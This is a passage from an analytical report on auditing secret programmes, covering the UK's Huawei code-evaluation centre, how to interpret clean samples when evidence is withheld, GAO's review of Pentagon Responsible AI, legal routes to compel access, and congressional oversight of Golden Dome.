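Britain tried a different arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. As Huawei's role in British networks grew, the company agreed with the government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget with the managers. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code. After a review by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, the government added an oversight board, according to one of the HCSEC Oversight Board's reports.

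The government had considerable control over an organisation it did not own. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their clearances and approved the centre's programme of work. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and the head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board. If the board could not agree, GCHQ made the final decision.

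Huawei kept control of the source code and of equipment deliveries to the centre. According to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), a Huawei executive was the board's deputy chair, and its members included two other Huawei managers and the centre's managing director. Every member had to confirm any change to those terms in writing, so Huawei could in effect veto changes.

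The company's money does not seem to have stopped the centre from reporting flaws. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) recorded that the centre, which then had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Many were elementary, such as default login details and memory errors in software exposed to the public. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* said that in 2019 the centre's work also led to the discovery of a vulnerability of "national significance", which was fixed before anyone exploited it.

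The board became less confident as the evidence accumulated. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre's work gave assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". According to Telecoms Tech News (2019), 2018 was the first year the board could not give this assurance. In 2019 it could offer only "limited assurance". The centre could probably be this critical of Huawei, its owner, because the government influenced who worked there and what they examined, and because the results went directly to Huawei's customers.

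### Matching the reviewed code to the deployed code

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions built from source code. If Huawei had given the centre one set of source code and used another to build the binaries it shipped, reviewers could have read every line they received and still missed a flaw in the network. The centre therefore planned to build the products itself from the code it had reviewed and compare the results with Huawei's released binaries, a check known as binary equivalence. The files could differ, but someone had to be able to explain the differences.

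By the end of 2018, eight years after the centre opened, the check was still not working on any useful scale. Huawei had provided four products for testing, and the centre had not finished validating them. Only one, a piece of broadband equipment, had a successful repeatable build, and no British operator could deploy that version because it was incompatible with other software in use. The board said it was not possible to be confident that the source code the centre examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks."

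The main cause was Huawei's disorderly build process. Some tools could produce different output from the same input, and the build computers contained leftovers from previous jobs. The centre could not easily recreate many of the environments in which Huawei's engineers had worked. A secret change to the code should have shown up as an unexplained difference, but ordinary carelessness was producing such differences too. There was no evidence that Huawei had substituted code, but the centre could not have relied on this check to detect it.

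Huawei had no obvious reason to put extra vulnerabilities in the copy it sent for review, so the faults the centre found there were probably in the networks too. Code the centre considered sound offered much less reassurance about the equipment in use, because the centre had not confirmed that the equipment ran the same code.

In 2020 Huawei met the NCSC's requirements for eight product builds. It also promised binary equivalence for every official release of its products for network operators sold in Britain from that December. But the board found no overall improvement in the quality of the software that year. Binary equivalence confirms that reviewers have the right code but doesn't measure its quality.

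### How Huawei and the government could still limit the centre

Huawei could slow the work without refusing anything. The government paid Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year, using cleared staff. In 2020 they found that hardware had arrived after the agreed date for six of nine requests, and earlier audits had reported similar delays. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted that the delays had not harmed the centre's work. The Board was more concerned about a contractual matter, linked to uncertainty over new telecoms legislation, that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, even though its right to choose had not changed.

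The government also limited what outsiders could learn. It told Parliament that details of which equipment the centre had evaluated were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. The board's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided against publication. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the board's work has since ended. The responsible department says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

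Protecting Huawei's secrets does not obviously explain this silence, since the board had said that its 2019 and 2021 reports each contained its full analysis and needed no confidential annex. But the board's terms of reference let the National Security Adviser decide who received its reports, so the public had no right to see them.

### Four terms to reuse

Four terms from these arrangements could go into almost any agreement on access to secret work.

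Letting the inspector choose items at random works only if the host first commits to a complete list of them. The agreement should also fix the number of choices in advance, because a host that sets the number on the day can reduce it to one. The host should learn each choice too late to prepare the item. Huawei's contract dispute suggests adding a term that no commercial arrangement may narrow the choice.

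If the host withholds something, it should have to provide substitute evidence on the same question by a set date. The IAEA's test is a better model for this term than a reasonable-effort standard, because the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether an effort was reasonable. The inspector should decide whether the substitute answers the question and be free to report that it does not.

For both sides to trust the equipment, they need to examine its design, agree on a limit to what it reveals, and have a way to check that nobody has altered the unit in use. This takes time, so work should start long before the inspection. Otherwise the auditor may have to use the host's own tools and trust their results.

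The host should also have to prove that the item auditors examine is the same as the one in use. Seals and custody records can prove this for a physical object. Inspectors can rebuild software and compare the result with the deployed copy, and for an AI model they would need to compare the tested version with the one in service. The proof covers only one version, so the host should have to repeat it after every update. Auditors should ask for a trial match before the main review, because if the host cannot produce one, they may spend years examining the wrong item.

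## What a clean result means when the audited party chose the evidence

Even under good access terms, auditors of secret work usually finish with some items unexamined. The withheld set consists of the items within an audit's scope that the audited party does not let the auditors examine. If the auditors find nothing wrong elsewhere, they have to decide how much they can conclude about the whole programme. That depends much more on how the audited party chose the withheld items than on how many it withheld.

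### One sample, two ways of withholding

Suppose a programme has 100 test files, 5 of which record a serious defect. The host withholds 10 files, and the auditors examine 20 of the other 90, chosen at random. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If the host's reasons for withholding the 10 files have nothing to do with defects, the auditors lose very little. Perhaps those files name a foreign partner. A random 20 from a random 90 is simply a random 20 from the full 100, so the first defective file has an 80 in 100 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, 79 of the remaining 99 places are outside the sample, so the second has a 79 in 99 chance of escaping too, and so on. The chance that the auditors miss all five is

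80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.319.

They therefore have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one defect.

But the host may instead have withheld all five defective files and five sound ones. The auditors then could not find a defect even if they read all 90 available files. In both cases, they see that the host withheld a tenth of its files and that they chose the sample themselves.

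The size of the withheld set can be misleading. If a host has 100 files, five of them defective, and withholds 50 for reasons unrelated to the defects, auditors who check a random 20 of the rest still have a 68 per cent chance of finding a defective file. If the host withholds only the five defective files, the auditors have no chance of finding one. An audit report that gave only the percentage withheld would make the second audit look much better than the first.

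### How far a clean sample should change the auditors' minds

Before the audit, nobody knows whether the five defects exist. Suppose the auditors think it equally likely that there are five defective files or none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of defects after a clean sample:

P(defects | clean) = P(clean | defects) × P(defects) ÷ P(clean).

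The denominator, P(clean), is the probability that defects exist but the sample misses them, plus the probability that there are none. If the withholding is unrelated to the defects, a clean sample lowers the auditors' probability of defects from 50 per cent to (0.319 × 0.5) ÷ (0.319 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or 24 per cent.

If the host would hide any defects it had, the sample is certain to be clean whether or not there are defects. The formula becomes 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), so the probability stays at 50 per cent and the auditors learn nothing about defects.

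Auditors usually don't know whether a host withholds evidence strategically or for reasons unrelated to defects. If they think the two equally likely, a programme with defects produces a clean sample with probability (0.319 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.66, so a clean sample lowers the probability of defects only to about 40 per cent. It also raises the probability that the host is withholding strategically from 50 to 60 per cent, because unrelated withholding might have left a defect in the sample.

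### Opening part of the withheld set

Auditors can learn much more if someone both sides trust, such as a cleared inspector general, opens a few of the withheld files. This person would choose the files at random and tell the auditors only whether each one recorded a defect.

Suppose the 10 withheld files include all five defective ones. Opening one file has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a defect. With two files, the chance of missing every defect is 5/10 × 4/9, so the chance of finding at least one is 78 per cent. With three files, the chance of missing every defect is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, so the chance of finding at least one rises to 92 per cent.

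The table starts from a 50 per cent probability that the five defects exist. Its last column assumes that the third party opened three withheld files and found no defect.

| How the host withholds | Chance that the auditors' 20 files reveal a defect, if five exist | Probability of defects after a clean sample | Probability after three clean withheld files as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unrelated reasons | 68% | 24% | 21% |
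| To hide every defect | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Either, equally likely | 34% | 40% | 15% |

Auditors learn more from three withheld files than from all 20 files outside the withheld set when the host hides every defect. The three files add little if the host withheld them for reasons unrelated to defects, since they are then equivalent to three more random files. Auditors who cannot tell which kind of host they have should therefore work hard to get a few withheld files opened, even if that means examining fewer of the others.

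The number of files withheld matters again at this stage, because a host can hide defective files among sound ones. If the host withheld 50 files, including the five defective ones, opening three would reveal a defect only 28 per cent of the time. Requiring a separate reason for each withheld file would make this padding harder.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation, like random selection in treaty inspections, assumes that the list is complete, the choice is random, and the host cannot alter a file after learning it was picked.

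The calculation also assumes that auditors will recognise the defect in any defective file they open. If they notice only half of the defects they look at, their chance of finding one falls from 68 to 41 per cent when files are withheld for reasons unrelated to the defects. Even noticing half may be optimistic for AI, where a test file can record a good score on a test that was too easy.

The host that hides everything is an extreme case, because it has to know where all its defects are. If it knows of only three and hides those, two remain among the 90 available files, and the auditors have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one. A host that runs its programme badly may know too little about its defects to hide them.

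Even when a host is honest, what it withholds may be related to where the defects are. It may withhold its newest system because that system is the most sensitive, and the newest system is often the least tested. The withheld files would then contain more than their share of defects, even if no one meant to hide any. Auditors should therefore consider what the withheld items have in common, as well as whether they trust the person who withheld them.

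Finally, AI systems do not always divide into separate items. If 100 applications all run on one faulty model, examining any of them might reveal the fault, and withholding 10 would hardly matter. But a fault may arise only when someone connects two systems that each work well alone. A sample of single systems could miss that fault even if the host withheld nothing.

### When silence is bad news

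An auditor might hope to avoid these calculations by treating any refusal as a confession. Economic theory partly supports this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. If proof costs nothing and nobody can fake it, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

Suppose many programmes have safety scores from 1 to 10, with each score equally common. If managers withheld a score, an auditor who knew nothing else about the programme would guess the average, 5.5. Managers with a score of 6 or more would therefore gain by showing it. The hidden scores would then range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so managers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average would then fall to 2, which would give managers with a 3 a reason to show theirs, and then those with a 2. In the end only managers with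 a 1 would withhold their scores, so the auditor could infer that any hidden score was a 1.

Secrecy breaks this chain because managers with good scores also have reasons to stay silent. Suppose security rules bar half the programmes at every score from disclosing their scores. The chain then stops early, and managers who are free to choose show scores of 5 or more and hide scores of 4 or less. The silent group has an average score of about 4.6, so a programme that scores 1 can pass for one that scores close to 5. An auditor who treated every silent programme as a 1 would misjudge six in every seven.

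The audited party may also be unable to prove its claims. If a manager can show only a summary, the auditor cannot rule out that it is misleading, so a good summary counts for less. The theory also assumes that the silent party has the information. An official who has never tested a system has no score to hide, and the auditor may not be able to tell whether the official lacks a result or is concealing one.

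A refusal to answer can still be informative if a sound programme would rarely refuse the same request. Suppose a programme with a defect always refuses, while a sound one refuses for honest reasons with probability *h*. If the auditor initially puts the probability of a defect at 50 per cent, a refusal raises it to 1 ÷ (1 + *h*). For a request to see a detailed sensor specification, *h* might be 0.9, so a refusal raises the probability only to 53 per cent. If a cleared auditor asks in a secure room whether anyone has tested the system at all, *h* might be 0.1, and a refusal raises the probability to 91 per cent.

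These values are guesses, but they suggest a useful order for an auditor's requests. If the host refuses to share a sensitive file, the auditor can ask for something less sensitive on the same subject, such as the date of the last test or the name of the person who approved it. Each further refusal is harder to explain by secrecy alone.

### GAO's audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon

A recent GAO audit shows how hard it can be to interpret evidence that comes from the audited party. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 in response to a provision in a Senate report, examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is meant to speed up the adoption of AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. It is based on ethical principles from 2020, a May 2021 memorandum that set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 lines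 of effort.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five military services, three agencies that deal with intelligence or threat reduction, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included software that recognises targets automatically and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps with limited supervision.

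EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the answers. Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether it would happen. Four said that none of their project's requirements, the written demands that the finished system must meet, matched the tenets. The answers were better on governance, where every component had taken at least one step to apply that tenet to its project.

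KJZZ, which carried NPR's story, instead reported the four officials as saying that their projects' requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". A project could fail to be aligned because one requirement out of twenty conflicted with a tenet, which is a much smaller problem than having no requirement that matched. EconoTimes' wording also makes the other six answers less reassuring, because one matching requirement might have been enough for an official to avoid the worst answer.

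### What the ten answers can show

These answers cannot give a failure rate for the department. GAO called its survey nongeneralizable, meaning the results apply only to the ten projects it covered, a small fraction of the 378 uses of AI that Pentagon officials had counted by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random and everyone had answered accurately, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

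Officials' answers can show that problems exist. Few people have reason to invent failings in their own projects, so an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of officials with a problem would admit it and 2 per cent of those without one would report one by mistake. Starting from even odds, an admission raises the probability of a problem to 97 per cent, while a denial lowers it only to 29 per cent. The four answers about requirements are therefore fairly good evidence of problems in those four projects, while the other six give weaker reassurance about theirs.

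The officials also risked less by being candid than they would in most audits. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and were not a "department instruction", although people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. Officials could therefore admit a mismatch without admitting that they had broken a rule, which makes their admissions easier to believe but less serious as findings of misconduct.

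Readers can't tell which answer about risk should worry them. An office may have identified risks because its system is dangerous or because it looked carefully. The four offices that identified none may have harmless projects, or may not have looked. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need to see how each office searched for risks and what it did about those it found.

The three "don't know" answers are similarly ambiguous. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, when nobody may yet have decided how to monitor the finished system. The same answer would be alarming for a system about to enter service. In either case, it is useful to know that the person answering for the project could not say whether the system would be monitored, even if it eventually is.

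Sometimes the officials could not have known enough to give a reliable answer. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An Air Force official might sincerely report that a purchased model had no known defect without having any way to find one. This especially limits an audit of classified AI, because the supplier may also have withheld information from the people the auditors are questioning.

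Timing affects the answers too. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where officials are supposed to resolve common difficulties, did not meet from late 2024 until that August. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one such difficulty. Two officials with similar projects could therefore have understood the tenets differently and given different answers.

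The policy has changed since then. In January 2026, a new Pentagon strategy specified that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An official who says today that a project follows Responsible AI may not mean quite what a colleague meant in the summer of 2025. GAO updated its case summaries with information up to March 2026, but the survey answers predate the new strategy.

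### Checking the answers against other evidence

Besides the survey, GAO used the Pentagon's own documentation, which showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort, or 45 per cent, were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials also told GAO that the division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts. These facts still came from the audited party, but an auditor can check them more easily than an opinion about alignment. For example, a payroll record would confirm the number of staff. An office may admit a shortage because it hopes for more money, though these officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during the office's restructuring.

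Two days after the AI report, GAO published an audit that used evidence the Pentagon had no chance to choose. Glenn (2026), in *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members' records from the Pentagon*, describes how auditors posed as a fictitious person and asked the military services for personnel records, making some of the requests deliberately faulty. The services processed 18 of the 26 requests. In one case, auditors intentionally left out some details, and the Army released personal information that it should have blacked out.

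The test was small, and GAO did not treat it as a measure of the department's error rate. The services' own reports were broader, covering 49 improper releases over five fiscal years that affected more than 1,000 people. But the test found an error without relying on anyone in the Army to notice or report it. Self-reports can reveal only failures that officials know about and are willing to disclose.

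Auditors could hardly test a classified AI system covertly, because the programme has to read them in before they can use the system. They could still withhold the questions until the test began. The staff would know a test was coming but could not prepare the system for those particular questions.

A less demanding check would be to ask for the documents behind a few randomly chosen survey answers, such as the list of identified risks or the monitoring plan. The auditors should choose the answers only after all of them have been submitted. If five of ten answers were wrong, checking three would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing at least one, the same as for opening three of the ten withheld files. If only two were wrong, the chance would be 53 per cent. Officials who knew about the check in advance would also have a reason to look up the monitoring plan before they answered.

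## Recording, challenging and reporting a refusal

Auditors of secret programmes should expect some refusals, many of them legitimate under exemptions in the law. To contest the others, auditors need proof, such as a signed letter that names the withheld record and gives a reason for withholding it. A committee chair can question a minister about such a letter but can do little with an unanswered email.

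### Getting the refusal on paper

After a refusal, the auditors should record in their request log which audit question the item would have helped to answer. They should then ask the official to reply in writing and give the legal ground, because the ground affects what they can do next. If the official says an auditor has not been read in, a nomination may solve the problem. If the official says the audit body has no authority to ask, lawyers will have to argue about it.

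The auditors next need to find other evidence on the same question. Under managed access the host must offer some, but elsewhere auditors often have to find it themselves. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) describes two attempts by GAO. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau refused to cooperate for much of 2025, GAO's analysts searched court filings, official notices and press releases. When GAO studied whether a senator's 11-month block on military promotions had harmed combat readiness, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would talk. GAO concluded, partly from the leaders' public statements, that the block had not affected readiness. Officers may be more candid about readiness in a closed interview than in public, so the missing interviews weaken that conclusion.

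If a secret programme has made no public statements, its auditors would have to turn to other sources that hold part of the answer, such as the contractor, the test range or the office that pays the bills.

If substitutes are not good enough, the auditors can go to more senior officials. David Walker, who headed GAO from 1998 to 2008, described weekly meetings at which managers asked whether each audit was having trouble getting records. He told Government Executive for its 2017 article *Trump Officials Rebuff GAO Auditors* that such trouble was rare and that GAO could usually resolve it by negotiation. In May 2026 GAO's leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies, but to keep track of deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in. Narrowing a request can save months, but it can also leave auditors with a question that the agency is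 happy to answer, so they should keep the original request on file and report what they gave up.

Auditors can tell the legislature about a refusal while the audit is still under way. In its 2024 annual report, GAO complained that the Department of Education regularly delayed giving it information. After members of Congress intervened, GAO found errors that had led 432,000 fewer people to apply for student aid. An auditor of a special access programme may be able to tell only a few legislators, and should find out at the start which committee leaders have access to the programme.

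### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

If these steps fail, the auditors have to decide what they can still conclude. Financial auditors have detailed rules for scope limitations, which are restrictions that keep them from getting evidence the audit needs.

The standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants require an auditor whose client imposes such a limitation to ask the client to remove it. If the client refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and tries to get the evidence another way. If that fails, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when the possible effects of the missing evidence are material, meaning large enough to influence a reader, but confined to one part of the accounts. This opinion states that the accounts are fairly presented except for those possible effects. When the possible effects are material and pervasive,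 the auditor withdraws, where the law allows it, or issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has no opinion on the accounts.

For example, suppose an agency will not let auditors into one warehouse, which holds 3 per cent of its assets. The auditors could probably issue a qualified opinion. If the agency withheld the payment records of every division, they would have to disclaim an opinion. Neither case would call for an "adverse" opinion, because the auditors have not found the accounts to be wrong. The Pentagon's auditors issued a disclaimer on the whole department's accounts every year from 2018 to 2024, largely because its systems and records could not support the figures.

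Most audits of secret programmes assess whether something works or follows the rules, rather than giving a single opinion on a set of accounts. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, covers these performance audits in the United States. It requires auditors to report significant constraints on their work, including denials of access and excessive delays. If a restriction stopped them from meeting one of the standards, they must also modify their usual statement that they met them all. Because the rule covers excessive delays, an agency cannot stay out of the report merely by delaying access instead of refusing it.

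The accountants' distinction is still useful for a performance audit. Suppose a department shows its auditors the test results for 38 of its 40 classified AI systems (invented figures). The auditors can report on the 38 and exclude the other two, much as in a qualified opinion. But suppose the department shows them the results for all 40 and withholds only its log of discarded test runs. It may have discarded the failures, so every result is in doubt and the auditors should disclaim an opinion.

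A disclaimer of opinion can suit an audited party with something to hide, because the programme continues and nobody has found fault with it. Auditors can make a disclaimer less convenient for that party by stating who refused what, on what ground, and which question they could not answer as a result.

### GAO's route to court

GAO can go further than most auditors because the U.S. Code lets it sue. The Comptroller General first sends the agency a formal letter, often called a demand letter, giving it 20 days to respond, and then reports any refusal to the President and Congress. GAO must wait another 20 days after that report, during which the President or the budget director can block some suits by certificate. It may then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can hold in contempt any official who defies its order.

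GAO could therefore sue 40 days after sending the letter. In practice, it sends few demand letters, and it did not sue for an agency's records until 2002.

That case concerned an energy policy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Two Democratic congressmen asked whom it had met because they understood that political contributors had attended some of its meetings. *Walker v. Cheney*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces the dispute from GAO's first questions on 8 May 2001. Cheney's office supplied some expense records and, later, the names of six staff members, but maintained that GAO had no authority to investigate. Walker sent his formal letter on 18 July and soon dropped his request for minutes and notes. He reported the refusal on 17 August, then held back after the attacks of 11 September. Nobody signed a certificate to stop him from suing,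 and he did so on 22 February 2002.

Judge John Bates dismissed the suit on 9 December 2002 without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which requires a personal and concrete injury. Bates held that Walker had no such injury, since he wanted the records only on behalf of Congress, and Congress had done little to show that it wanted them. No committee had requested or subpoenaed the documents, and neither house had authorised the suit. Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had urged Walker to continue, but not on their committees' behalf. In 1980 Congress had given GAO a general power to sue, but Bates doubted that this showed what Congress wanted 22 years later.

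GAO did not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive branch. *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, a critique on the House oversight committee's website, objected that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency may sue polluters despite having only an "institutional" interest in enforcing environmental law. The comparison is imperfect because an agency that sues a polluter is doing the executive's job of enforcing the law, whereas GAO was asking a court to order the executive branch to hand papers to the legislative branch, which Bates was very reluctant to do. A suit against a company for its records might worry a judge less, since it need not set Congress against the President.

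Congress responded to part of the ruling in the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*. The act restates GAO's authority to sue and requires courts to recognise its "continuing force and effect" until Congress repeals it, so a judge can no longer easily dismiss the authority as out of date. But standing comes from the Constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot change. Bates cited a 1997 case in which the Supreme Court held that members of Congress lacked standing even though a statute expressly allowed them to sue. GAO appears not to have tested the 2017 wording in court.

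GAO would have a better chance if a committee first issued a subpoena for the record and the full House or Senate endorsed the suit. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a House committee can have standing to enforce its own subpoena. Even with both steps, GAO might not get the record. Bates pointed to two 1970s cases in which Congress had taken both. In one, the appeals court decided that a Senate committee had not shown that it needed President Nixon's tapes, and in the other it told the two sides to negotiate.

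The Cheney dispute lasted 19 months from GAO's first questions to the dismissal of its lawsuit, and the task force published its energy policy in the first month. An agency could replace a classified AI model several times in that period. A demand letter is therefore more useful to an auditor than a lawsuit, because the agency must describe what it is withholding and give a reason within 20 days.

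The 2017 act also requires an agency that receives a GAO recommendation to tell GAO and several congressional committees, within about 60 days, what it has done or plans to do in response. If GAO formally recommended that an agency grant access to a record, the agency would have to explain its response to those committees without anyone going to court.

### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

GAO has had more reason to use these powers since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. NOTUS reported that at the staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders spoke of "significant access issues" and named five bodies as particularly uncooperative: the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office), the Departments of Commerce, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, and the Small Business Administration. Edda Emmanuelli Perez, GAO's general counsel, told staff of "some outright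 denials". Some agencies had withheld data that they used to provide without difficulty, and others had not acknowledged that an audit was taking place.

Some agencies argued that GAO lacked authority because the audit request came from a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party (in 2026, a Democrat). The argument has a basis in the statute, which requires GAO to evaluate a programme when a committee asks and does not mention ranking members. But the same section of the U.S. Code provides for evaluations on the Comptroller General's own initiative. GAO could probably answer the objection by citing that authority in its formal letter.

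The objection may also matter much less in practice. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, Defense Daily reported, so many of the ranking members whose requests agencies rejected can expect to become committee chairs.

Another complaint was the burden of answering. When GAO examined whether the administration was unlawfully withholding funds, Mark Paoletta, then the budget office's general counsel, called GAO's requests "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive." Large requests do take officials away from other work, and GAO can address that complaint by asking for less. Paoletta later wrote from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that GAO's study there served "hyper-partisan" Democrats, and narrowing the request would not address that complaint. The five agencies did not answer NOTUS's questions about their conduct.

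Emmanuelli Perez also said that GAO was getting what it needed for most of its work, and that it does not track how many audits run into access problems. Without a count, GAO cannot tell how common these refusals are, show Congress a trend, or compare how often agencies refuse. The five agencies are all civilian, and none of their reported reasons concerned secrecy. Their conduct suggests that officials have become more willing to refuse GAO access, but it is only indirect evidence about classified programmes.

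### Golden Dome and the power of the purse

Congress, unlike GAO, can stop funding a programme whose officials will not explain it. The planned Golden Dome missile shield is a good test of this power because it is expensive, secretive and dependent on new money.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, asked the Golden Dome programme for briefings on its plans. By August 2026 it had received none, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). In May CBO had estimated that building and running such a shield for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. The Pentagon's figure was $185 billion to deploy it over a decade. David Mosher, head of CBO's national security division, told a Washington audience, "I know nothing about what they're actually building." The next day General Michael Guetlein, who runs the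 programme, called the high estimates false and said that the people making them were "not estimating what we're building".

Guetlein's criticism resembles the Air Force's complaint in 2020 that GAO had not seen enough of its secret work, but here the refusal did not cause the disagreement. CBO had priced the shield that Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for, using existing systems such as Patriot missile batteries. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reported Mosher as saying that knowing more about the Pentagon's plan would not have changed that estimate. He and Guetlein could both be right, because they were pricing different systems. The refusal did more harm by preventing CBO from estimating the cost of the system the Pentagon is building, for which Congress still had only the programme's own figure in August.

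The Pentagon says little because, it argues, adversaries would exploit the details. That may justify keeping the design from the public, but a briefing in a secure room would not have made it public. The Pentagon was also less careful elsewhere. In December 2025 it published a contract solicitation with figures on the speed and altitude at which space-based interceptors would have to work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*.

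Congress had trouble getting information too. In July 2025 it gave the programme almost $25 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The law divided the money into broad categories, such as $7.2 billion for sensors in space. Lawmakers ordered a detailed spending plan, which they had not received by that December.

In January 2026 the appropriations committees complained that they could not "effectively assess" the resources for parts of the Golden Dome programme or oversee its plans for the year, and they wrote new demands into the statement accompanying the 2026 defence spending bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*, the Pentagon had two months from the bill's signing to produce a spending plan for 2025 to 2027, broken down by budget line and based on the system's design.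 MeriTalk reports that the plan had to include measures of cost, schedule and performance, and that the committees also wanted quarterly updates and a master test plan for flight, ground and cyber testing. A separate budget volume for Golden Dome is due each year from fiscal 2028.

These demands had two weaknesses. First, instructions in an accompanying statement are not usually legally binding unless the act itself adopts them, although agencies tend to follow them because the same committees write next year's budget. Second, the bill provided about $13.4 billion for Golden Dome, and as far as the published accounts show, the committees did not make any of it conditional on the plan.

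The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon complied partially at best, though no public document appears to establish whether it delivered the spending plan or the test plan. The January statement used figures from a first instalment of the Pentagon's plan for all the reconciliation money, so Congress had received that instalment. The committees may have received more in classified form. But in August 2026, well after the two months had passed, members of both parties were still complaining that they did not know which weapons the shield would include, which areas it would protect or which budgets would pay for it. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledged "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration sent details of its whole 2027 budget request, but added more reporting requirements.

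By then Congress could no longer withhold most of the earlier money. Guetlein said in August that the programme had obligated, or legally committed, 90 per cent of $22.5 billion, which would leave about $2.3 billion. But he also needed Congress to find funds for 2027. Without them, he told an industry audience, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding", according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026).

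The administration had requested about $17.5 billion for 2027, all but $400 million of it through another reconciliation bill. In November, Senate appropriators instead proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary annual funding, saying that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). They were trying to make the programme's funding more secure, so the cut is not evidence that Congress punished it for withholding information.

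The proposal could still improve oversight. Reconciliation gave Guetlein more freedom over how to spend the money than an ordinary appropriation would, and annual funding would bring him back to the committees every year. Congress could also withhold a tenth of the $9.4 billion until the spending and test plans arrived. The programme would then have $8.46 billion to continue its work and an incentive to send the plans to get the other $940 million. Lawmakers who want the shield built will be reluctant to stop its funding altogether, and the Pentagon knows it, so a threat to withhold a small part is probably more believable.

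### Control of what the public can read

An auditor who has seen everything may still be unable to publish all of it, because the agency that owns the secrets reviews the draft for classified material. The Yellow Book requires auditors to say in the report that they have left something out and why. An auditor can also ask the agency to justify each deletion separately, which makes it harder for the agency to remove an embarrassing sentence along with a secret one.

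GAO withholds some reports entirely from the public because they contain information that the audited agencies have classified or otherwise controlled. For decades it did not publicise a list of these reports. R Street Institute's *GAO opens up about secret reports* describes how GAO began to post their titles, starting with those issued since 2014. Outsiders who see a title learn that GAO has examined the subject, and they can ask a member of Congress to read the report or press for its release. The institute noted that a 1979 report on laser-guided weapons was still missing from GAO's website, which makes it doubtful that anyone routinely checks whether old restrictions are still needed.

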